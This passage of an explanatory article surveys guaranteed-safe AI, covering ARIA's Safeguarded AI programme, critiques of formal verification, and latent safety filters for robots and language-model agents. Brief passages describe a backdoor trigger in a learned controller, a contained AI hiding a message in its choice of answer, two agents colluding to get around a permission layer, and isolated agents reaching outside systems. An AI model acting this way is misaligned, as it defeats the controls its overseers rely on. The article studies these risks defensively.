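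In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the main phase of the machine-learning area. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so many of the abilities a dedicated team would have developed seemed likely to arrive soon anyway. Dalrymple also thought the selection would probably have ended with no winner. ARIA moved the £18m set aside for this work to the tools and expanded the toolkit's scope from the control of physical systems to software, hardware and other areas.

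The Fermat proof came nine months later and supports the forecast for proofs. It is weaker evidence about the area's other tasks, such as writing accurate models of a power grid, where no kernel can detect the AI's mistakes.

In 2026 ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of the applications area, a funding call for work on physical systems, and moved the focus to cybersecurity. The original demonstrations were meant to show a way of deploying AI that carried much less risk than a general-purpose chatbot. The plan assumed that developers might hold back the AI systems most open to misuse. ARIA says the pace of progress has proved that assumption wrong. The first-phase projects are running to their planned end. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

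Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser. In the new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann gives a further reason for the programme's change of aim. International agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely to come in time, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

None of these reasons is a finding that the guarantees failed. The second-phase demonstrations never took place, so they provide no evidence for or against the method on physical systems.

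Ammann cites HACMS as a precedent for starting with cybersecurity. This programme of the US defence research agency DARPA put formally verified software on real machines, including a crewed helicopter, and the software withstood sustained attack by testers. Software also suits the method because its world model is easier to get right. For a firewall, the disturbance is whatever data an attacker sends, and the bound can include every possible message, whereas nobody can list every possible road surface. But the model can still fail to match the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware.

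Ammann writes that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust concentrates in "the specs and surrounding assumptions". Part of the programme therefore develops ways for people to inspect these, for example by showing them hidden assumptions and counterexamples. Physical systems are a later target. One design Ammann describes for them has a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for the behaviour of all three together.

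## Objections to guaranteed-safe AI, tested on the filter

Some criticism of guaranteed safe AI targets a stronger claim than the 2024 framework makes. Tegmark (2023), in *Provably Safe AI*, argued that guardrails, which only try to avoid harm, aren't enough against a superintelligent adversary, so harm should be impossible "according to the laws of physics". Tegmark also helped write the framework, but its guarantees hold only in a world model and can be bounds on a probability.

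The best-known reply to guaranteed-safe AI is Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the software-testing library Hypothesis, likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it. One complaint is that nobody can verify the weights of a large model. Even a small one has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle.

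This complaint applies to only some proposals. In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple compared unsafe AI to uranium, which engineers use inside a containment vessel. The contained AI writes software or small neural networks and proves that they meet stated criteria, and only the proven products leave containment. The filter is similar, since its proof doesn't involve the controller's parameters. The complaint does apply when the proof includes a network, such as a learned V.

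### Whether a proof only moves the problem

Hatfield-Dodds makes a more general objection to world models: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world and that the verification is sound.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that any strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit. They add that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure it by other means. That seems right, but people can make a system safer without ensuring that it meets a specification. For example, better brakes make the vehicle safer even if nobody knows how steep the road gets.

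Researchers who work on formal methods accept that the gap exists and disagree mainly about how much it matters. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) warns that guarantees are only as good as the model. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) counts the limits of a proof as a strength because they tell the reader exactly what the evidence covers. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) points out that an AI agent's record of a payment within its budget doesn't show that the seller charged no extra fees. It proposes that the parties agree on which assumptions they accept, who is responsible for them, and what happens if they fail.

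Proof cannot close the whole gap. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) points out that when a requirement is written in ordinary language, no computation can decide whether the formal version is faithful to it, so an authorised person has to judge.

The example of the vehicle and the wall supports both sides. The designer still has to find evidence that the push towards the wall stays below 1 m/s², because the formula p − v²/6 contains none. But this is easier than showing that no controller will ever drive the vehicle into the wall, which covers endless cases, because an engineer can investigate the push with an accelerometer.

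The vehicle can also keep checking the answer as it drives. Suppose it is coasting towards the wall at 3 m/s, with speed readings that can be off by 0.1 m/s, when the push rises to 1.5 m/s² and stays there. Just after 0.8 s, the readings show a gain in speed that no push within the bound could have caused, even allowing for reading errors. By then the vehicle has covered 2.9 m and is moving at 4.2 m/s, and it needs another 3.5 m to stop. So if the vehicle is at least 6.5 m from the wall when the push rises, a monitor that applies the brakes will prevent the crash.

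If the push rises at a gap of 2 m, the monitor does not help. V reaches zero and the filter brakes after about 0.1 s, before the stronger push is detectable in the readings, and the vehicle hits the wall at about 1.3 m/s. In the flights by Fisac and colleagues, the monitor worked against the fan partly because the fan's effect grew gradually.

Needing a monitor doesn't mean the filter's guarantee isn't real, because the guarantee is conditional and the monitor checks one of its conditions. According to an article from the University of York, detecting a change isn't enough, because the system also has to work out what the change means for safe operation. The filter can do this for the push, since a larger bound gives a new V, but a monitor for something the model leaves out has no such formula.

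The proof may also not describe the actual machine. If a garage fits cheaper brake pads, the theorem still holds, but only for the car with its original pads. Ammann lists this as an open problem, since a regulator who didn't produce the proof needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system being approved. For physical machines, that probably means regular inspection, which is much less convenient than checking a proof on a computer.

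### Whether the world is too complex to model

Critics also argue that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which to derive a guarantee, and that even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a stripped-down bacterial cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In 2024 a team that included Google scientists published a detailed map of about a millionth of a human brain, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes.

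A guarantee can hold without most of this detail. The filter, for example, never forecasts gusts or slopes, because the bound on the push covers them. In this sense a model can be accurate without being exact, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to represent uncertainty instead of removing it.

Starting conditions also matter less if the system can measure its state again. If the push can be anything between −1 and 1 m/s², a prediction of the gap is uncertain by 1.25 mm after 0.05 s, but by 50 m after 10 s. A vehicle that reads its position every 0.05 s never has to rely on the ten-second prediction, but it does need to know that it can still stop, which it can check using V.

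Some decisions can't be rechecked and corrected later. Once a laboratory has made a dangerous virus and someone has released it, there may be nothing that can stop it the way brakes stop a vehicle, so the long prediction has to be right. DNA synthesis is therefore a much harder case than the vehicle, and it is the example both sides use most.

Hatfield-Dodds objects to a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should formally verify that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds argues that this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since nobody yet knows what all the DNA in humans does. Supporters reply that they meant something narrower, such as a machine that refuses any sequence not on a list approved by a biosafety board. The proof would then show that the machine enforces the list, and the board would be responsible for judging which sequences are safe.

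Dalrymple and colleagues propose both versions. They suggest synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. They also suggest an AI system that must verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a bound, which requires a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease. The objection is strong against the second proposal but weak against the first.

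A coarse rule that errs on the side of refusal lies between the two. For example, the machine could reject every sequence that codes for a protein able to help a virus enter human cells. Checking this is far easier than simulating a body, but still beyond current methods. The rule would also block some useful gene therapies and miss sequences for toxins, which can kill without infecting anyone.

Knowing less about the push also restricts the vehicle, because a wider bound on the push shrinks its safe set. At 10 m from the wall, the filter allows 7.7 m/s with a bound of 1 m/s², but only 1.4 m/s with a bound of 3.9 m/s². With a bound of 4 m/s², the guarantee is still sound but useless, because the vehicle may not approach the wall at all. So the complexity objection is wrong if it means that a complex world rules out guarantees, but right that a designer who knows too little will get a useless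 one.

Supporters hope that AI will fill the gaps in knowledge. Dalrymple and colleagues describe one route, in which language models write world models as programs that people can read, and they expect accuracy to be a main difficulty. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested how faithful such models are. Of 135 AI-written models of games, 134 passed the mechanical checks, which look for errors such as invalid code, but only 28 matched the reference model exactly. The average structural score was 0.366, where 1 means full agreement. The language models tended to add structure that wasn't in the game, such as an extra level of bidding, while in open-ended situations most left out necessary structure.

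Requiring an exact match is demanding, because two models can differ in form and still behave alike, and the paper leaves a comparison of behaviour to future work. The models were also uncorrected first attempts. Even so, the result fits experience with filters, where omitting a state such as brake lag does more damage than getting a number wrong. The paper notes that a correct planner can't compensate for such errors, because it calculates safety from the model and not from the actual situation.

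### From dangerous plans to accurate models

Dalrymple and colleagues have another answer to the complexity objection. Many of the worst scenarios assume that an AI can make complicated plans and carry them out reliably, which is possible only in a world predictable enough to plan in. So, they argue, if AI systems can become powerful enough to seriously threaten humanity, it must also be possible to build sufficiently accurate world models.

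The vehicle gives a counterexample, showing that a model can be good enough for planning a disaster but too vague to rule one out. Suppose the push is known only to lie between −4 and 4 m/s², and the throttle and brakes can each supply 4 m/s². The vehicle is 30 m from the wall and moving towards it at 3 m/s. A controller can guarantee a crash by holding the throttle down. The push can at most cancel the throttle, so the speed never falls below 3 m/s and the vehicle reaches the wall within ten seconds. Under the same assumptions, no filter can guarantee safety from any distance, because the push can also cancel the brakes.

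A plan needs only one course of action to work, while a guarantee has to cover every action the AI might take and every way the world might respond. If an AI has 20 independent plans and each has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. The AI can also choose the plan whose results are easiest to predict, such as one that relies on software instead of public opinion.

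A defender of the argument could say that this vehicle might crash without any AI, so the guarantee is too demanding. Ammann mentions specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, which require far less knowledge. Whatever the push is, full braking never brings the vehicle closer to the wall than the throttle would, so a filter can reject the throttle without a bound on the push. This works only when one action is better in every case, which was not true of Sahin and colleagues' car on a track, where the best steering command depended on the grip.

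The defender can also choose which boundary to defend. The filter's disturbance bound has to be correct only on one level set of V. Similarly, a guard doesn't need to understand every place an AI could reach, as long as it can always stop the AI at a boundary it does understand.

The remaining argument is that accurate models could exist, but that doesn't mean anyone can obtain them. The planning AI's knowledge may be spread through its weights in a form nobody can read. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a readable world model may still be easier to get than a readable AI, since the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. But chess is an unusually favourable case, because nothing outside the rules can affect the game.

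### Whether the effort belongs elsewhere

Hatfield-Dodds would prefer direct threat modelling, listing what could go wrong and asking why each item would or wouldn't be a problem. Others would put the effort into testing or into several imperfect layers of protection. These methods give different kinds of evidence.

Testing is a weak way to rule out rare failures. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably less than one per million miles. That estimate is generous, because a vehicle that fails once per million miles on average would complete a million miles without a failure 37% of the time. At 95% confidence, a million safe miles supports only an upper limit of about three failures per million miles.

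Testing is even weaker against an opponent. Suppose someone has hidden a trigger in the vehicle's learned controller that makes it accelerate at the wall when the measured gap is 7.31 m and the measured speed is 2.94 m/s. Gaps up to 20 m and speeds up to 20 m/s, in steps of 0.01, give about 4 million combinations. A tester who tries 100,000 of them at random has a 2.5% chance of finding the trigger. With the filter in place, nobody has to find it, because the filter will brake in time anyway. Dalrymple told ARIA that proofs are also much harder for an AI in training to game, since they have to hold in every case, not only in the test cases.

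Proof is just as helpless where testing is strong. If the brakes deliver 3.5 m/s² instead of 4, an afternoon of braking tests will probably show it, and no amount of proving will. For the vehicle, the methods compare as follows:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | The lorry behind belongs in the failure set | Whether the vehicle actually avoids the lorry |
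| Testing | The brakes deliver 4 m/s² on the surfaces tested | Other surfaces, and a hidden trigger |
| Proof | No controller can reach the wall in the model | Brakes weaker than the model assumes |
| Run-time monitoring | The push is now above its bound | A change that leaves no room to stop |

Both sides accept that no row can replace another. Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification in the portfolio of methods. Dalrymple and colleagues also call for a portfolio, in which methods that need few resources, such as testing, are ready first, and for several layers of protection. The two sides mainly disagree about how much to invest in proofs about open-ended systems.

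One argument for investing more is that the work can be reused. Thorough tests have to be repeated for each new AI system, while a specification and a verification method can serve many. The filter partly supports this. A new controller requires no new proof, but new brakes require new measurements and a new V.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that formal verification gives "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions", but that the methods of the time couldn't give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. AI has since become far better at proofs, which helps more with verifying software than with justifying assumptions about people and the physical world.

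Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that verified software can replace general AI, because machine learning will keep outperforming other methods at the tasks it does best. Dalrymple's own estimate is that 5% to 12% of GDP could eventually run on problems specified so tightly that only one answer is correct, which stops a contained AI from hiding a message in its choice of answer. Even at the upper end, 88% of the economy would need some other form of protection. A filter doesn't have to replace machine learning, because the learned controller still runs the system most of the time.

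The talk's last point is that AI built only as a tool won't stay one. Somebody will ask it in a loop which action to take next and connect the answers to a robot, which makes it an agent. The vehicle's filter brakes at V = 0 whether a person, a tool or an agent is driving, but only if every command passes through it. That is easy to arrange for a vehicle whose only controls are a throttle and a brake, and much harder for a system that can act in many ways.

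## Filters computed inside learned world models

The filter for the vehicle and the wall starts from two equations written by hand. There is no usable formula for how an open bag of sweets folds, or when the sweets slide out, as a robot arm lifts it. Researchers therefore train a neural network on recordings of the robot to predict what follows an action. They compute the filter inside this network, which is called a learned world model.

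### Building the filter

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, call the result a latent safety filter. For the bag of sweets they recorded 1,300 runs of a real robot arm. In 1,000 of these the arm moved at random, in 150 a person made it lift the bag without spilling, and in 150 the lift ended in a spill. They then built the filter in four steps:

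1. An encoder compresses the images from two cameras into a latent state, a list of about 98,000 numbers that stands in for the physical state.
2. A second network predicts the next latent state from the last few and the robot's action. Training reduces the difference between its predictions and what the encoder computes from the images that actually followed.
3. People label the images in which sweets have already fallen out. A classifier l learns to return a negative number for those latent states and a positive one for the others, so it takes the place of the margin function.
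4. Reinforcement learning, which improves a network by trial and error, approximates the value function.

The value function has to satisfy

V(z) = min { l(z), max V(z′) },

where z is the latent state, z′ is the predicted next one, and the max runs over the robot's actions. The worst margin is either the present one or the best that the robot can still secure from the next state. No grid could cover so many numbers, so the researchers train one network to estimate V and another to choose the action that keeps V highest. Both learn from short simulated runs inside the learned world model, called imagined rollouts, so the training causes no further spills.

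The filter predicts the latent state that the proposed action would lead to and takes over if V at that state is at or below a threshold. On the robot, the threshold was 0.3 instead of zero to allow for errors.

The third step is the method's main attraction because people only have to recognise a spill in a picture instead of defining one mathematically.

Nakamura and colleagues tested how much accuracy the approach loses, using a simulated car with three state variables, for which a grid solver can compute V. The filter received images and the car's heading. It misclassified 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe, compared with 1.1% and 0.8% for a network trained on the true state and the true dynamics. The training runs had covered the whole area, but when the researchers left right turns out of the training data, the filter treated states as unsafe if the car needed a right turn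 to escape.

### Tests with a bag of sweets

On the real robot, the nominal controller had learned to lift the bag by its closed end. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and in three of those four only one sweet fell out. The filter also worked on bags of a different colour. It failed on two kinds of stiffer bag from another brand, probably because the learned world model had no data on how such bags move.

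A least-restrictive filter can also prevent spills by stopping the robot from doing anything useful. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) tested the smoother alternative, which picks the safe action closest to the one the controller proposed. The nominal controller had learned from both safe and unsafe demonstrations. Each filter ran 20 times from each of three starting positions. The nominal controller always grasped the bag badly from one position, always grasped it well from another, and did either from the third.

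| Filter | Spilled | Stalled without lifting | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Least-restrictive | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Smooth | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The smooth filter needed two changes to the training. A classifier's output jumps from one extreme to the other at the edge of the failure set, so V is almost flat elsewhere and barely shows which of two actions is riskier. The researchers penalised steep slopes in the classifier, which makes its output change more gradually. Without this penalty, the smooth filter stalled as often as the least-restrictive one. They also trained V on simulated runs by the nominal controller, since V had otherwise learned mostly from cautious actions.

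After sixty trials without a spill, the true failure rate could still be about 5%. The paper claims no formal guarantee, because every part of the filter is an approximation. Whether a guarantee is possible depends on how replacing the equations with a network affects each of its conditions.

### The error in the predictions

The model condition has a partial replacement. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, restate a result that Lutkus and colleagues published in 2025. Let φ be a safety function of the latent state, similar to V. Suppose the filter uses the smooth rule, so that in the learned world model φ never falls faster than γφ per second. Let e be the largest difference, over all the states considered, between the rate at which the latent state really changes and the rate that the network predicts. If L is the steepest slope of φ, the error can speed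 up the fall of φ by at most Le, so in the real system

dφ/dt ≥ −γφ − Le.

When φ has dropped to −Le/γ, the right side is zero and φ can fall no further. The margin is therefore Le/γ, proportional to the prediction error. With L = 2, e = 0.1 and γ = 1 per second, it is 0.2. A designer can subtract this margin from φ in advance, but then has to check that the smooth rule can still be met at the new edge.

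Unlike the margin in the shift rule for neural value functions, this one doesn't grow with the length of the run. Below zero, the smooth rule requires φ to increase, and at −Le/γ the required rate of increase matches the fastest rate at which the error can push φ down. A larger γ shrinks the margin but lets the system approach the edge faster. A steep φ enlarges the margin, which is another reason to smooth the classifier.

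The error e is hard to determine because it is the worst case over every state that the system might reach, and recordings show the error only in the states that the robot visited. A small e also does not show that the learned world model is good enough for safety, because e measures only errors in the quantities that the latent state contains.

### When safe and unsafe states look the same

Suppose the vehicle is 12 m from the wall on a level road, moving at 6 m/s with no disturbance, and its controller proposes full braking. A lorry is following at the same speed, and its driver brakes at the same moment, but the lorry can brake at only 2 m/s². The vehicle stops after 4.5 m and the lorry after 9 m, so the lorry hits the vehicle if it started less than 4.5 m behind. Full braking is therefore safe if the lorry is 10 m behind but not if it is 3 m behind. In the second case the vehicle should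 brake at 2 m/s² instead, which still stops it 3 m short of the wall.

Now suppose the encoder keeps the gap and the speed but drops the lorry. Both situations then have the same latent state and the same proposed action. A filter that works from the latent state must accept full braking in both or reject it in both, so it is wrong in one of them. A better classifier or threshold can't change this.

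The prediction error doesn't indicate the danger either. The lorry doesn't affect the vehicle's gap or speed until it hits, so the network can predict both perfectly up to that point. If it does, e and the margin Le/γ are both zero, and the filter classifies the state as safe until the crash.

An encoder trained only to predict the next latent state accurately can drop such information without increasing its training loss, as long as the rest stays predictable. Similarly, *Towards Safe World Models* notes that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable that matters for choosing a safe action.

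Mootz and colleagues demonstrate the problem on a simulated cart that balances a pole on a track, where failure means leaving the track. Their encoder keeps the pole's angle and how fast it turns, but drops the cart's position and speed. They started two runs with the same pole angle but the cart in different places. The latent states and prediction errors were identical throughout, yet one cart ran off one end of the track after 1.8 s and the other ran off the opposite end after 9 s.

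They prove that no certificate can exist in an example where the hidden quantity is not reflected in the latent state, grows without limit, and makes the system less safe as it grows. If the hidden quantity settles down, a certificate can still exist with a second margin, D, which is the most that true safety can fall below a reference value among reachable states that share a latent state. True safety then never drops below −(Le/γ + D).

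The same change to an encoder can increase one margin and reduce the other. The researchers trained 30 encoders for the cart in the ordinary way and 30 with the added requirement that the cart's position be recoverable from the latent state. The requirement raised the average prediction error from 0.96 to 1.29, but it cut the typical estimate of D from 0.80 to 0.03, on a scale where safety is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at its ends. With γ = 4, the two margins left a usable safe region for 29 of the 30 encoders with the requirement and for none of the ordinary ones. Choosing by prediction error alone would have favoured the ordinary encoders. These results are estimates from samples, and the test was easier than one with a camera because the encoders received the true state instead of images.

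### Disturbances without a physical meaning

The recursion for V includes no disturbance, so the original latent filter relies on the predictions being right on average. For the vehicle, a disturbance is an acceleration in m/s², which an engineer can measure. But the numbers in a latent state have no units, and an arbitrary change to them may not correspond to anything that could physically happen.

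*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) defines a disturbance as a change to the network's predicted probability distribution over next latent states. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the original, a standard measure of how much they differ, must not exceed a set limit. The new distribution must also rarely produce latent states unlike those in the training data.

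Both limits come from conformal calibration on held-out recordings. The researchers take the largest value at any step of each recording, then choose a limit that a new recording has, for example, a 99% chance of staying within. Because each recording contributes its largest value, that probability applies to a whole run, whereas Liu and colleagues' calibration for the robot arm covered only one step at a time. Another network then learns to lower V as much as possible within the limits while the safety controller learns to raise it, which restores the two-player game.

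The researchers tested this on a simulated car with a known disturbance that pushed it at up to 0.3 m/s in each direction. They compared each filter's output with an exact solution.

| Disturbance set | Unsafe states classified as safe | Safe states classified as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Calibrated | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| Half the calibrated radius | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Twice the calibrated radius | 0.7% | 73.3% |
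| Calibrated radius, no limit on unfamiliar states | 0.0% | 75.9% |

The choice between a generous and a tight bound also arises for the vehicle, but a poor choice has much worse effects here. Doubling the vehicle's bound from 1 to 2 m/s² raises the gap it needs at 3 m/s from 1.5 to 2.25 m, whereas doubling the latent radius made the filter reject nearly three-quarters of the safe states.

A real robot arm had to slide a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The researchers covered the spatula with different kinds of tape to imitate changes in oil and friction, which the robot couldn't measure. They replayed 50 recordings on each of three surfaces. Modeling the disturbance cut the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

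The 99% applies to recordings like those in the calibration set. Seo and Bajcsy point out that the search for the worst disturbance steers the predictions away from such recordings, which may weaken the guarantee. The search also can't find outcomes that the learned world model can't represent, so it misses a lorry that the encoder dropped.

### Detecting wrong predictions during operation

A filter with a learned world model can check its predictions at every step by comparing the latent state it predicted with the one the encoder computes from the next image. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses the distance between the two to adjust the filter while it runs. The filter records recent distances and sets a radius that should cover most of them. The radius, which is capped at a value set by calibration, tends to grow when the latest distance exceeds it and shrink otherwise.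 The filter then searches the region within that radius of its next prediction for the lowest V and uses this value to decide whether to take over.

Another way to detect errors is to train several networks and check whether their predictions disagree. Cao and Bansal show how this can fail, using a simulated car that drove onto a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks had all learned from the same data, so they made the same wrong prediction and barely disagreed, and the car hit an obstacle. The distance between prediction and observation rose as soon as the car entered the patch, and a filter that used this distance steered the car away in time.

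They also replayed recordings of a real robot arm throwing a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, with 480 runs across four filters. In one test with camera images that were ten steps (two-thirds of a second) old, their filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the next best.

The method's theorem is much weaker than these results. With the settings used on the robot, it guarantees with at least 75% probability that the error exceeds the radius in at most 45% + 17/T of the steps in a run of T steps, which is 62% for a run of 100 steps. The theorem limits prediction errors, not failures, and the paper says that the method offers no formal safety guarantee. Since the filter reacts to errors after they occur, it has the same weakness as the vehicle's monitor when the push rises close to the wall. It also can't react to the missing lorry, which causes no prediction error.

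### A threshold with a proven error rate

Unlike these methods, a theorem from November 2026 gives a proven limit, for a single step, on how often a filter lets a dangerous action through. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) consider a filter that computes a danger score for each proposed action from the latent state and the action. If the score reaches a threshold, the filter refuses the action and applies a backup policy instead, such as full braking.

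Call a state recoverable if the backup, started there, avoids failure and brings the system to a place where it can stay safe indefinitely, such as a standstill. A hazard is an action that takes the system from a recoverable state to one that isn't recoverable. The theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The system starts the step in a recoverable state.
- The dynamics are deterministic, and the backup's action depends only on the state.
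- The researchers fixed the encoder and the score before looking at the calibration data.
- The new hazard and the n calibration hazards are exchangeable.
- There are enough calibration hazards. For a miss rate δ, n must be at least 1/δ − 1.

The threshold is the k-th lowest score among the calibration hazards, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. With δ = 5% and n = 19 calibration hazards, k is 1, so the threshold is the lowest score. The filter accepts a new hazard only if it scores lower than all 19. The new hazard is equally likely to hold any rank among the 20, so the chance of this is at most 1 in 20.

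If the filter refuses an action, the system follows the backup for one step, and the new state is recoverable because the rest of the backup's safe run remains. If the filter accepts an action that isn't a hazard, the new state is recoverable by definition. The system can therefore leave the recoverable states only if the filter accepts a hazard, which has probability at most δ in one step.

The bound holds for any encoder and any score, even a poor one, but it covers only one step. Over 20 independent hazardous proposals, a 5% miss rate gives about a 64% chance of at least one miss, and without independence the union bound is 100%. Keeping the total below 1% by the union bound would require δ = 0.05%, which takes at least 1,999 calibration hazards. After a miss, the system may be in a state from which the backup no longer works, and the theorem gives no guarantee for the next step.

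Exchangeability is the hardest assumption to meet. In the paper's experiment, the calibration hazards come from random actions, while a planner chooses actions that look good in the learned world model. The planner's hazards may be exactly those that the filter is worst at recognising. Extending the bound to a planner's proposals is future work. Until then, the guarantee lacks the original filter's most useful property, that it works with any nominal controller.

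### Measuring what a latent state costs

A calibrated filter can always reach its target miss rate by refusing more actions, so a worse latent state leads it to refuse more safe actions. To measure this, Mootz and colleagues group similar latent states and similar actions into cells and compute the overlap, which is the share of safe recorded actions whose cell also contains a hazard.

Suppose the vehicle's recordings contain 100 safe proposals of full braking, and 70 of them fall into cells that also contain a hazard, such as braking with a lorry close behind. The overlap is then 70%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all 70 to avoid accepting any recorded hazard. It can accept the other 30, so 70% is the lowest share of safe proposals it can refuse.

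In the test, a planner pushes a simulated ball through a U-shaped maze to a goal. A block stands at a random place in the maze, and only the camera images show it. The researchers compared three designs that use human safety labels differently in training. For each design, they calibrated the same kind of classifier to a 2% miss rate.

| Where the safety labels enter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
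|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier on top of a finished learned world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| The training of the learned world model itself | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| A separate encoder trained only on the labels | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The planner also reached 72% of the goals without a filter, but 37% of those runs ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. With the separate encoder, these figures fell to 6% and 1%. The other two designs had wall contact rates of 1% or less, partly because they so often stopped the ball altogether.

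All three filters accepted about 2% of all hazards, as the theorem predicts. But the filter on the unmodified latent state accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused. Its overall rate was still about 2% because it caught nearly all the hazards that the walls caused, which were more common.

To check whether the block was missing from the latent states, the researchers made 600 pairs of scenes. The scenes in each pair differed only in the block's position, which made the same proposed action hazardous in one and safe in the other. With the unmodified latent state, the filter could not distinguish the two scenes in any pair, although the block was in the images. The filter with the separate encoder judged both scenes correctly in 86% of pairs.

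The overlap depends on the size of the cells. When the latent state was divided into twice as many cells, the overlap fell to about 85% for the unmodified latent state and 37% for the separate encoder, though the ranking didn't change. The results also come from one maze and one learned world model. Still, they suggest that a filter should use its own encoder, trained on safety, instead of the planner's.

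### Which conditions became statistical

Timing is the only one of the guarantee's seven conditions that keeps its old form, because an engineer can still measure it with a clock. Cao and Bansal's filter takes 40 ms per step, within the robot's limit of 67 ms. The model, the disturbance bound and the value function now depend on error rates measured on recordings. So does the failure set, which a classifier learned from labelled images and which can't include a failure that the images don't show. The safe start also depends on a network's estimate of V.

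The state condition has changed the most. A filter can allow for sensor errors by keeping a margin based on their size. If the encoder has left out the lorry, there may be no margin that helps, and the filter can't detect the omission from its own data.

In Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking, these filters belong at the lowest level that includes a world model, the trained black-box simulator. An expert who audits the vehicle's two equations can see that they don't include a lorry, but can't tell from a learned model's 98,000 unnamed numbers whether it leaves one out. A stronger verifier wouldn't help, because its proof would cover only the model. Engineers can test a black box for a particular omission, as the pairs of scenes did for the block, but only if they think of it first.

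## Language-model agents and other open-ended systems

The vehicle's filter examines only the vehicle, not the controller, so whether its guarantee carries over to a powerful AI system depends mostly on what the AI's outputs act on. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a language model that plans a robot's movements from written instructions. A safety layer uses recorded data, a noise bound and a Lipschitz constant to compute the states the robot could reach under each plan, then adjusts the plan to avoid collisions. The safety layer needs facts only about the robot, even if the language model has billions of parameters.

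### What a transfer needs

A system needs five things before the filter's guarantee can apply to it:

- **An observable state.** The vehicle can measure its gap and speed.
- **Dynamics with a defensible bound.** Somebody must be able to say how the state changes, and justify a limit on everything the equations leave out.
- **A failure set definable on that state.** Given the gap, anyone can tell whether the vehicle has hit the wall.
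- **A fallback that is always safe.** Full braking works from every state in the safe set.
- **A known reaction time.** The filter must know how long it takes to act and how long it has.

A correct V and a safe starting state also matter, but only once these five items exist. The table applies the list to four uses of AI.

| Requirement | AI setting power-grid controls | Agent behind a verified permission layer | Agent that produces verified software | Assistant giving general advice |
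|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observable state | Frequency, voltages and line loads | The layer's own records | The program's variables | The conversation, but not the person's situation |
| Dynamics with a bound | Physics, with a limit on sudden outages | The layer's code, for every possible request | The programming language's rules, for every possible input | No reliable model of how people act on advice |
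| Failure set | Frequency, voltage or load outside its limits | Forbidden operations | Any breach of the specification | Harm, which has no agreed definition |
| Safe fallback | Conventional control with reserve power | Refuse the request, if nothing urgent depends on it | Don't release the program | None that works every time |
| Reaction time | Seconds | Unlimited, because the request waits | Unlimited, because the proof comes before use | Minutes to years |

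The power grid is the system most like the vehicle. Its frequency falls when customers use more power than the generators supply. Suppose the grid runs at 50 Hz and its spinning machines store as much energy as it delivers in five seconds. The stored energy is proportional to the square of the frequency, so a shortfall of 5% lowers the frequency by 50 × 0.05 / (2 × 5) = 0.25 Hz per second. If the largest outage removes 5% of supply and the filter lets the AI cut at most another 3% at once, the worst shortfall is 8%, and the frequency falls by 0.4 Hz per second. If failure means dropping below 49 Hz, the reserves have 2.5 seconds to respond. Switching the generators off would cause a blackout, so it is not a safe fallback.

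A permission layer approves or blocks each of an agent's requests, such as opening a file or sending a message. Suppose an agent may read a confidential file and may send email, but must not send email after reading the file. The layer can enforce this by recording whether the agent has read the file, and a short proof covers every possible agent. But if the agent can copy the file to a shared folder, a second agent can email it, because the layer doesn't track the copy. The proof also covers only requests that pass through the layer. In July 2026, supposedly isolated AI agents reached outside systems, so the assumption that agents cannot bypass the layer needs its own evidence.

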